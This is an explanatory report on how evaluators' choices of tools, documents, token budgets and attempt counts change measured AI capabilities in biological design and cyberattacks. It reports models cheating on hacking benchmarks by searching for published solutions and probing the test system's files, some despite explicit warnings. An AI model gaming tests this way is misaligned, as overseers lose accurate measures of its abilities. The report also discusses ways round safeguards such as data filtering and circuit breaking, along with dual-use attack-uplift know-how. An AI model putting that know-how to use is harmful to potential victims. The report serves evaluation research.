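Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions for a routine DNA assembly, and a person loaded them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts worked, a better success rate than in simulation. They suspect this was because the person kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas the model did not always check its work in simulation.

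### How much the design tools add

Neither SecureBio benchmark tested the models without tools, so neither can measure the affordance gap. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models with and without tools on 30 tasks. Each task asked for small changes to a protein that would increase some hazardous property. The researchers scored the proposals against existing measurements and made nothing in a laboratory. An average change scored zero, and each standard deviation above average added one point.

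The models averaged 0.359 in one attempt without tools, and 0.475 with six design tools and up to four rounds of revision. The share of their proposals that fell in the most hazardous tenth of measured changes rose from 21.4% to 23.5%. Random choice would give 10%, so the models had most of their advantage over chance without tools.

Even that modest gain may not come entirely from the tools, because the models also had more chances to revise. Wang and colleagues ran a control with extra rounds and no tools, but its results were too noisy to separate the two effects. Weaker models tended to gain more, but some of that pattern could be luck, since a model that happens to do badly at first will tend to improve on its next attempt.

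The small average gain is weak evidence about harder design problems. Each proposal changed a single building block of a known protein, and a language model can do fairly well at that task using only its training data. Designing a whole new protein depends much more on software. *DRYLAB-Bench* also ran models at low reasoning effort wherever their developers allowed that setting, which may have limited how well the models used the tools.

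### Agents that install their own software

ABLE's designers installed the tools in advance, so the models skipped a step that people often fail at when they try to use research software. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) tested that step too. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview had to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early stage of much drug research. They started with no design software, installed open-source programs themselves, and worked for 24 to 48 hours with no human input on design decisions.

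Two contract laboratories made and tested Claude's 1,320 protein designs, and 354 (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier public competition. For another target, none of Claude's 90 designs worked.

Claude started with about 16,000 words of instructions, which Anthropic had revised over several trial campaigns. About a third was scientific guidance, and the rest explained how to manage a long project, including how to check results and spend the computing budget. That budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for a group of 14. Shanehsazzadeh did not run the models without the instructions, so nobody knows how much of the 27% depended on them. An amateur could not have written the instructions,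 but anyone can copy them because Anthropic published them.

Anthropic also left out several well-known programs because of their licences. Criminals would probably ignore the licences, and a state laboratory might also have private software and data.

### Sixteen viable genomes

In the most striking recent result with specialised tools, experts used genome models to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*). This is much harder than designing one protein, because a single mutation can make even a very simple genome useless. The experts used a well-studied bacteriophage as their template. The models generated thousands of candidates, and the team made and tested nearly 300, of which 16 were viable.

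CSIS emphasises how much specialists contributed. They adapted the models, filtered the candidates by computer, had the DNA synthesised and screened the results in a laboratory. The study therefore shows what experts can do with genome models, but provides little evidence of what a novice could do with the same software. It also provides limited evidence of the models' own contribution. A reviewer on PREreview objected that an earlier draft had no explicit baselines, which made it hard to tell how much of the success came from the genome models.

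Success rates like these determine how much laboratory work a designer needs. If each design works with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n designs works is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − h)^n

A laboratory would have to make and test more than 50 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success at the bacteriophage study's success rate of about 5%. For protein binders, it would need 23 designs at a typical rate of 12.5%, but only 10 at Claude's 27%. These estimates would hold only if designs succeeded independently, and the target with no successes in 90 shows that they don't. Still, better software can partly make up for a laboratory's small size, though it can't replace the laboratory.

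### Who could use these tools

The software is often easy to get. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that many of the tools and data from drug companies are already proprietary, and that open-source ones, including those from universities, are the greater concern. Expertise has been the larger obstacle. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects AI to reduce this obstacle by helping people choose a tool, operate it, fix problems and understand the output. Lee, Worland and colleagues cautiously reached a similar view in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (RAND, June 2026). They found that seven agents could manage initial interactions with such tools, and called for targeted tests of design ability.

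Choosing a tool is no longer much of a barrier, since the best models in ABLE picked a suitable one every time. Installing and running it is no longer a reliable barrier either, at least for someone with good instructions and a few thousand dollars. It is less clear whether interpreting the results is still a barrier. Cai, Kleist and colleagues describe an agent that correctly named the gene behind a cholesterol variant and cited a genome model's score as evidence, although the model had scored two other genes higher. A specialist might have noticed the contradiction, but a novice would probably have missed it.

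*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so an autonomous agent may help an unskilled attacker more than a chatbot would. The agent still wouldn't give the attacker the practical skill to make and test a design, and trials of novices in real laboratories have shown much smaller effects than written tests.

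Trained biologists who have a laboratory but little experience of computational design would probably gain the most. The agent supplies the skill they lack, and they can test its proposals and report what failed. A state programme with its own computational specialists needs the agent less, though it might use one to explore many more designs.

### Refusals and withheld results

The public evidence is thinnest for the strongest models. Seven of the 15 models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, refused every ABLE task. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of 90 attempts. It averaged 0.754 on the other three, far above the overall average, but three attempts are too few to show what it could do without its safeguards. Five Chinese models in the same study refused nothing, and one of them, Kimi K3, had the highest score without tools.

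Researchers also withhold details for good reason. Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues do not disclose which virus ABLE uses, which property the models had to improve, or the exact scoring method. Liu and colleagues leave out the prompt for the DNA-screening task. Outsiders therefore can't check whether those tasks resemble a real threat, or rerun them with a better toolkit to see how much the scores rise.

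Some developers use sequence-design tasks to test versions of their models that don't refuse requests. According to the profile *Dyno Therapeutics*, the gene therapy company of that name supplied one for Claude Mythos Preview, based on unpublished sequences so that the model could not have seen the answers. Participants must work out from a small set of measurements how a sequence affects function, then design better sequences. Fifty-seven people from the American machine-learning and biology job market have taken the same test. Comparing the same non-refusing model with and without specialised design software would measure the affordance gap more directly, and a developer could publish both scores without revealing the task.

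## Documents, search and knowledge of the target

Hacking tools and design programs are of little use to an attacker who doesn't know what to point them at. An evaluator therefore also has to decide what the model may read. The information falls into three kinds:

- General literature is what anyone can find by searching, such as textbooks, scientific papers and explanations of hacking techniques.
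- Reconnaissance means facts gathered about a particular target, such as which software a hospital runs and who looks after its network.
- Documentation explains how a product or procedure works, or how it fails. It includes manuals, source code and vulnerability reports.

| | What an attacker normally has | What tests usually do |
|---|---|---|
| General literature | Nearly all of it, through ordinary search | Supply it if the model has internet access, and otherwise leave the model to rely on memory |
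| Reconnaissance | Whatever the attacker has managed to gather, sometimes over months | Name the systems to attack, but say little about the people who run them |
| Documentation | Source code and flaw reports for open-source software, often only the finished program for commercial software, and nothing on a flaw that nobody has found | Often hand over the source code and a description of the flaw |

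Reconnaissance is the hardest of these to reproduce. The Binance thieves studied the company's engineers, but the invented company on a cyber range has no staff to study. Documentation is much easier to vary, because a researcher can add or remove a file and rerun the same model.

### With and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, early 2024) tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, including website plug-ins and Python packages. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet fixed. The agent had a command line, a browser and web search. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it also had their public descriptions, and one (7%) when it did not.

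The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of single tries. It exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory doesn't explain the result. Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the difference between success with and without the description is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 98% with the description and from below 1% to 32% without it.

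An attacker without a description has to do two things, so:

chance of success = chance of finding the flaw × chance of exploiting it once found

Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited one of them. If the description had helped only with finding flaws, GPT-4 should have exploited about 87% of those five, or roughly four. The description therefore seems to have helped with exploiting them too, though five cases are very few. An agent that has listed the right flaw among several possibilities may not know which one to pursue.

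An attacker looking for unpatched machines can read the same public descriptions, so the 87% figure is the better guide to what GPT-4 could have done for them. The 7% figure is closer to what it could have done for an attacker who needs a flaw that nobody has reported.

Fang and colleagues also gave the description to weaker models, GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. Documents, like the Incalmo toolkit, help only models that are already good enough to use them.

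### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison across a series of levels, each giving the model more information than the last. The benchmark has 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, and the model has to write an input that crashes the program by triggering one particular flaw.

| Level | What the model receives | The situation it resembles |
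|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | Searching for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a text description of the flaw, typically about 24 words | Working from a brief public report |
| 2 | Also a record of where the program crashed | Working from a detailed report |
| 3 | Also the developers' fix and the corrected code | Studying a fix to attack systems that haven't installed it |

Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a fix repaired, so Level 3 is less generous than it may look. Anyone can do this with open-source software on the day the fix comes out.

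GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, 9.4% at level 1, and considerably more at levels 2 and 3. So the same model could look nearly harmless or fairly capable depending on which files the evaluator included.

Most published CyberGym scores are for level 1. The security company depthfirst notes in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that the best result rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 83.1% in April 2026, when Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's score. The company wants the industry to move on from level 1. A score of 83.1% leaves little room to measure further progress, and an evaluator can't tell from it how often the model would have found the flaw without the description.

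### Any flaw will do

CyberGym's level 0 is harder than a real attacker's job because the model gets credit only if it triggers the flaw the benchmark's designers had in mind. A real attacker can also use any other flaw they find that breaks the program.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor to CyberGym, gave models the source code and a working copy of the program, and asked them to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. GPT-5.4 triggered some flaw in 67.9% of the 920 tasks, but found and repaired the intended one in only 22.2%. The lower figure is more useful to a defender who wants a particular flaw fixed, while the higher one better indicates what an attacker could do. Even then, an attacker who can crash a program is still far from controlling the computer.

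*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Google's V8 browser engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, models received the source code, a description and an input that triggers it, but not the developers' fix. They had to write an exploit that used the flaw to run forbidden code. With standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

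Those totals exclude 69 cases in which Mythos Preview took control by using a flaw other than the one supplied, and 90 in which GPT-5.5 did. Usually the model found a more useful flaw nearby, but occasionally it treated the supplied flaw as unusable and searched for another. Counting every successful attack raises Mythos Preview's score from 17% to 25% and GPT-5.5's from 13% to 23%. Excluding these cases makes sense for comparing models on the same problem, but it understates what the models could do for an attacker.

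Together, the two benchmarks allow a rough estimate of how much supplying the flaw helps a model. GPT-5.4 exploited 38 of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs, or 7%. If it can find a flaw of its own in 68% of such programs, and those flaws are as easy to exploit as the supplied ones, its chance of getting from source code to a working exploit is about 5%. Supplying the flaw would then add only about two percentage points, compared with 80 in the GPT-4 experiment. That experiment mostly used website flaws, which are often simple to exploit once someone points them out. The two-point estimate could easily be wrong, because flaws that a model finds by itself may be easier or harder to exploit than average. But it suggests that for ordinary programs, exploiting a flaw had become a bigger obstacle than finding one.

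Governments and developers now rely on tests that give the model the flaw to exploit. UK AISI and CAISI used one such test, *ExploitBench* (2026), to assess Kimi K3, and Anthropic reports both ExploitBench and ExploitGym results for Mythos 5.1. Scores have kept rising, and by November 2026 OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber solved nearly half of ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*.

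A high score on such a test is direct evidence about attacks on systems with known, unpatched flaws. It is weaker evidence about attacks that need a new flaw, since the ability to exploit flaws and the ability to find them may not improve together. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) found a large and real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, but the model's gain in finding flaws was unclear because spending on the search rose along with the number of reported flaws.

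Evaluators can measure finding a flaw separately from exploiting it by running the same test with and without a description of the flaw. In *AgentXploit* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the target's code, the time limit and the method of checking success are the same in every mode. In one mode, the model receives a description of the flaw. In the others, it doesn't receive the description, the flaw's public identifier or any discussion of the fix.

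Withholding documents still makes a test much harder. BB Arena, an independent benchmark, gives models no source code or hints about its 100 unpublished web targets. Its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranked Claude Opus 5 first in late November 2026, with 22 targets solved. The gap between 83% on CyberGym and 22% on BB Arena doesn't show how much a description helps, because the targets and scoring differ too much. Better software can make up for some of the missing information. *PenForge* (2026) describes a system that assembles specialised agents during an attack. Without descriptions, it exploited 12 of 40 web flaws within five tries, while the best earlier systems exploited four.

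### Supplying what a model never learned

In biology, the most important information is often in the general literature, and some developers try to limit what a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several language models from scratch, using a filter to remove text related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents in the main stage of training.

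The filtered models were as good as an unfiltered one at unrelated subjects. They did much worse on questions that stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, and no better than chance in one format. Researchers can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the missing subject matter.

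Putting a passage in the prompt was far more effective. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, then tested the models on the questions with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Filtering had removed facts from the models' parameters, but the models could still use facts supplied in the prompt.

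The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. This stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence they tested worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

A question set without documents would therefore understate what an attacker could do with a filtered model. It would correctly show that the model doesn't know the material, but an attacker can add it in seconds. The affordance gap is positive, and it could be especially large if the developer filtered the training data well.

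O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may not give an attacker much uplift, since a person with a search tool could read the same papers without the model. That objection is fair for their experiment, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is less convincing when the necessary facts are spread over hundreds of papers and the reader can't tell which ones to trust. The experiment provides little evidence about such tasks, because the models were small (6.9 billion parameters) and the researchers had already found the right passage for them.

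A developer that hosts its own model could apply this result by training the model without the hazardous material and supplying the documents only to users it trusts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. But the developer of an open-weight model can't control what anyone puts in the prompt.

### Looking up the answer

A model with internet access may find a published solution, as GPT-5 did in CAISI's tests. Many capture-the-flag puzzles come from old competitions, and contestants often post their solutions.

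In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a public benchmark whose puzzles the models could search for online. They checked every run for two kinds of cheating: searching for a solution to the puzzle, and looking for the answer in the test system's files. Searching for a general technique didn't count.

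With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 times, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. Of the 167 runs with any cheating, 161 included a web search for the solution. Earlier audits found far less cheating. CAISI reported it in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The rates differ partly because Kouremetis and colleagues counted unsuccessful attempts and included a condition with no warning.

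They also repeated the test with two warnings. The milder one told models to solve the puzzle legitimately. The stricter one listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instruction | Puzzles passed | Passed with no sign of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Mild warning | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Strict warning | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point difference in the top row to cheating, which is probably too much. If the models could not have solved the puzzles they cheated on, the honest rate would have stayed at about 26% with a warning, but it rose to about 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles without a warning, eight of them honestly, and 20 with the mild warning, all honestly. It had evidently been looking up answers to puzzles it could solve.

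The researchers' method of identifying cheating may also have overstated its effect. They counted a search as cheating if its wording showed that the model wanted a solution, whether or not it found one, so some of the 78 passes may have been honest solutions that followed a useless search. Lookups perhaps inflated scores by five to seven points on average, rather than 15. This estimate is uncertain because each model tried each puzzle once per instruction, and luck alone could change a model's total by about four puzzles.

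Warning models against cheating is a better check for leaked solutions than subtracting every suspicious pass, which could make a capable model look weak. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but it isn't completely reliable. Under the strict warning, eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and the number of runs with attempts to find the answer in the test system's own files rose slightly, from 15 to 20.

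### When a lookup should count

The models that received no warning broke no rule. They used their search tool to pursue their goal, as a human hacker would have. The lookup is a problem because it succeeds for a reason that won't apply to a real target.

Someone attacking a hospital can look up how a type of attack works, read a public report on a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, and perhaps download code that exploits it. But they won't find a page explaining how to break into that hospital's network unless someone has already done it and published the details. A test should give credit for a lookup if an attacker could find equivalent information about the real target.

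Borderline cases, in which a lookup helps without giving away the whole answer, are common. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), which concerns research questions rather than hacking, separates three degrees of leakage. Search results may reveal only that the question belongs to a benchmark, give background that narrows down the possible answers, or contain the answer itself. In a hacking test, the second degree is the hardest to judge, because a page that names the type of flaw in a puzzle resembles a vulnerability report, which an attacker may or may not have.

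Whether a test should accept the use of public exploits depends on the threat model. ExploitGym's rules disqualify a model that merely reproduces a known public exploit, which is sensible in a test of whether the model can write an exploit itself. If the concern is a criminal attacking unpatched servers, reproducing a public exploit should count as a success, because that criminal would download a working one.

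Disconnecting the model from the internet prevents it from finding the solution, but also takes away the literature and flaw reports that attackers use. An offline test may therefore understate the danger for one task, while a test with internet access may overstate it for another. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by building new targets, keeping them private and leaving search available. The model can then look up techniques and known flaws but finds no published solution, roughly like someone attacking a new victim. The model may still harm outsiders through a live connection, as in AISI's July tests. Replacing the connection with a stored library of documents removes that danger, but the evaluator has to guess what an attacker would want to read.

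Using new targets also keeps a model from reusing solutions it remembers from training. Memorization seems to be a smaller problem for tests based on real flaws, although the evidence is limited. Shi and colleagues compared flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on both. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 21.7% of the older flaws and 13.0% of the newer ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but a comparison this imprecise could easily miss a real effect.

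## Computing effort, repeated attempts and time

A model with the right tools and documents can still fail because the test ends too soon. Besides the token budget, evaluators may limit the number of steps (each usually a command and its result) or the elapsed time. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), for example, describes an experiment that stopped each search for a software flaw after two hours. Evaluators also choose how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results into a score.

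Reporting the average success rate rather than whether a model succeeded at least once can change the result a great deal. On ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once in nine of the ten. The average is the better guide to an attacker who gets one chance at a target, while nine in ten is closer for one who can keep trying.

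### A 2% chance, a hundred times

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as batches of protein designs: if each independent attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2% per attempt, that chance is 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100. An evaluator who runs such a model ten times will therefore see only failures 82% of the time, while an attacker who runs it 100 times will probably succeed at least once. The affordance gap is nearly 70 percentage points, even though both have the same tools, prompts and documents.

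The 87% figure depends on three conditions. The attacker must be able to return the target to its starting state after a failure, since otherwise the second attempt isn't a repeat of the first. They must also be able to recognise a success, or they can't tell one right answer from 99 wrong ones. And the attempts must differ, which they won't if the model keeps making the same mistake.

The formula also applies only to a single task, not to an average over many. Suppose a model averages 2% on a set of 100 puzzles. If its chance is 2% on every puzzle, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87 of them. If its chance is 20% on ten puzzles and zero on the other 90, the average is still 2%, but no number of attempts will solve more than ten. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in real data. The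 formula fitted each mathematics problem and each task of getting around a model's refusals, but the average improved much more slowly because a few cases were very hard.

### Targets that cannot be reset

Someone who takes apart a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like. An attacker on a live network may not be able to, because a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or the owner may block the attacker's address after a suspicious request. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of target non-stateful and the second stateful, because past actions change the second's state.

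If a network shuts the attacker out after five failures, a 2% chance per attempt adds up to less than 10%. Or suppose that each failure has a chance d of alerting a defender who shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 2% and d at 10%, that comes to 17%, however many attempts the attacker can pay for.

Attackers can get around this by practising on a copy of the target, as GTG-10007 did with security products, or by spreading their attempts over many victims. If any of 100 similar companies will do, and the model has an independent 2% chance against each, the chance of at least one success is back to 87%. A lockout therefore protects a particular company much better than it protects companies in general. AISI's ranges start afresh for every run, so ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are more like attacks on ten similar companies than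 ten attacks on one.

### What $36 of computing bought

Wei and colleagues tested five methods to measure how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small computing budget and no outside help. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, with an existing scaffold for security puzzles. Their main test had 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students, and they set aside another 54 for practice.

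| What the attacker changes | What the researchers did | Use against a target that allows one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Allowed up to ten attempts per puzzle | None |
| Steps per attempt | Raised the limit from 10 to as many as 30 | Some, though the agent can't undo a mistake |
| Prompt | Had the model rewrite its instructions after each failure | None |
| The model itself | Retrained it on 33 of its own successful practice runs | Yes, if done beforehand |
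| Workflow | Had the model redesign its own scaffold, using practice scores as a guide | Yes, if done beforehand |

All five methods helped. More attempts and more steps brought diminishing returns, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. Rewriting the prompt worked better than trying again, and needed only one extra call to the model each time. Retraining improved the model on puzzles it had not been trained on, but too much of it made the model's attempts more alike, so repeated attempts then helped less.

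The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test puzzles in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. Rewriting the prompt gave the largest gain, raising performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to above 81%. The computing budget was eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, which cost less than $36. Against targets that allow only one attempt, the attacker has to rely mainly on retraining and redesigning the agent, which uses up much of a small budget before the attack begins.

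Part of the improvement comes from comparing 58% on one attempt with a higher figure that counts a success in any of several attempts. Counting this way is fair for a target the attacker can reset, but adding the same gain to a forecast for a live network would be a mistake. The size of the gain won't carry over to current models either, since a model that already solves 95% of a set has almost no room to improve. The experiment is better evidence of how little money and skill an attacker needs. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators, at a minimum, to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped.

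### Longer runs on AISI's ranges

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* examines how giving a model more tokens affects its progress in a single long attack. It compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32 steps of "The Last Ones" and the seven steps of the industrial range "Cooling Tower". Progress was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Supplying a larger budget takes no technical skill, unlike supplying a specialised toolkit.

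Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of "The Last Ones" with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, a gain of just under two steps per doubling. If this pattern held, a billion tokens would add roughly six more steps, which would still not reach the end. The pattern might not hold, because some steps are harder than others.

No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts, in April 2026. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The earlier version's failure on "Cooling Tower" had been the best available evidence for about a month, and it was overturned by a better model rather than a larger token budget.

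Large budgets also matter for narrower tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's self-contained hacking tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. These late successes are probably concentrated among the longest tasks. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token cap mainly prevents agents from completing long tasks.

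This affects the trend that AISI publishes, which uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The trend tracks a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling time as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a low cap lowers their scores more than those of older models.

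With the larger budget, AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon rises from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolation, because in May the longest task in the set took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI kept the low cap because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Longer tasks would solve that problem, and AISI is building harder tests.

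### Where more computing stops helping

Outside hacking, extra tokens sometimes barely improve scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, raising the token budget from 64,000 to 5 million added about 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points.

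AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues' other results support this. When they told models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, further tries added 25 points to the score. Without that feedback, they added nine points, even though a right answer on any try still counted.

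A similar problem appeared on HealthBench. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of conversations that met their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%. The models could evidently produce better answers, but they didn't reliably recognise them and sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents gained less from repeated runs because they often failed to pick the right result.

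A plateau may therefore reflect a missing affordance rather than the limit of the model's ability. In a written biology test, the model can't find out whether its protocol would work. Someone with a laboratory and the right training could test it, so they might get more from ten different answers than the test score suggests. But checking a protocol takes days and materials, while a hacking agent can check an exploit in seconds, so a large token budget on its own should add less to a biological threat than to a cyber one.

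### $100,000 on one problem

Most cyber tests are cheap per run. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are Chinese open-weight models.

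Anthropic spent roughly $100,000 on a single problem, about the cost of 10,000 average AISI runs. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that American standards officials were considering as protection against future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of Claude Mythos Preview worked on the attack for about 60 hours, with access to published research and mathematical software. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

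The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK. A test capped at $60 would very probably have recorded a failure on this problem.

HAWK also met the conditions for productive spending, because the model could repeat its experiments without limit and check the result. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack code runs in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers supplied as a challenge. Anthropic's other main result, which cost about the same, was an improved attack on a shortened form of the AES cipher. Nobody could run that attack in full. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a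 month to convince themselves it was correct.

The comparison is limited because breaking a signature scheme is mathematical research, which may need a larger budget than breaking into a company. Anthropic also published no success rates for smaller budgets, so the HAWK attack might have been possible for $10,000, or might have needed luck even at $100,000. Some real attacks are far cheaper. In an AISI experiment on a real cloud system, a model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens.

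### A budget for each attacker

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues assumes a budget of up to $1,000 for a technical non-expert and up to $10 million for a company that sells intrusions. At AISI's prices, those budgets buy very different numbers of 100-million-token runs. The middle row is the cost of the HAWK attack.

| Money spent on tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
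|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11 runs | 21 runs | 840 runs |
| $100,000 | About 1,200 | About 2,200 | About 84,000 |
| $10 million | About 118,000 | About 217,000 | About 8.4 million |

Ten runs of Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" cost about $850, so the cost of AISI's usual test already matches what the non-expert could spend, but it is less than a ten-thousandth of the intrusion company's budget. A developer could use the usual test to argue about the risk from non-experts, but would need a much larger test, or a different kind of evidence, for the company.

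Money is only a rough guide to what an attacker can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro is very cheap, but it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones", and hundreds of runs are useless if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. Attackers with stolen API keys may spend far more than they have. Token prices also fall, so a token budget that represents an amateur this year may be too small next year.

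The evaluator also has to decide whether to spend the budget on a few long runs or many short ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Against a target that allows one attempt, the long run is better. If the attacker can reset the target, 25 short runs use the same number of tokens and would succeed at least once 72% of the time, provided each has an independent 5% chance. But if the task can't be done in 2 million tokens, all 25 will fail.

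Experiments show the same trade-off. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that ten shorter attempts beat a single long attempt only when the total budget reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens, and that newer models gained less from splitting the budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which tested budgets up to 100 million tokens, found that progress within a run eventually slows enough that starting over works better. An evaluator who doesn't know when this happens needs to try both one long run and several shorter ones.

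One way to choose a run length is to calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost first falls as the budget per run grows, because very short runs rarely succeed, and later rises, when extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a criminal who wants profit from any victim. An intelligence service that wants one particular network would probably keep spending well beyond that budget.

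### A curve instead of a score

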